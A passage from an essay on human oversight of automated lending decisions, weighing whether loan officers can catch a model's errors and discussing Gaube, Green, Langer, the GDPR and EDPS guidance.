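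Gaube and colleagues offer a partial reply by arguing that oversight can be useful without being perfect. They define it as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they describe three increasingly demanding ways of doing this. A person can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so that together they outperform either alone. Officers who can't do the third may still prevent some harm. Oversight can also be spread over several layers. The officer looks at single verdicts, while an analyst who sees thousands of them can notice that the model rejects the self-employed twice as often as before. A study of individual reviewers would not measure the analyst's contribution.

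Another reply is that catching errors isn't the reviewer's only purpose. The baker may want to show his supply contract to a person, and the GDPR's right to human intervention lets him do that. The officer who listens to him needs to understand lending but hardly needs to understand the model. This is a good reason to keep an officer available for appeals, but a weaker reason to have her confirm every decision.

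Green proposes reversing the burden of proof rather than removing people. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Langer and colleagues' empirical tests could supply the evidence about oversight.

User studies suit this purpose better than the auditor's, because the question is about the tool, task and staff together. They are most useful for rejecting a plan, since officers who miss most of the wrong verdicts in a test are unlikely to do better in the daily queue. If officers do well, the bank can follow up on the job with the simulated anomalies on the EDPS list. If they do badly, hiring more reviewers may be the wrong response. The EDPS says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should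 not go into production until it is fixed.
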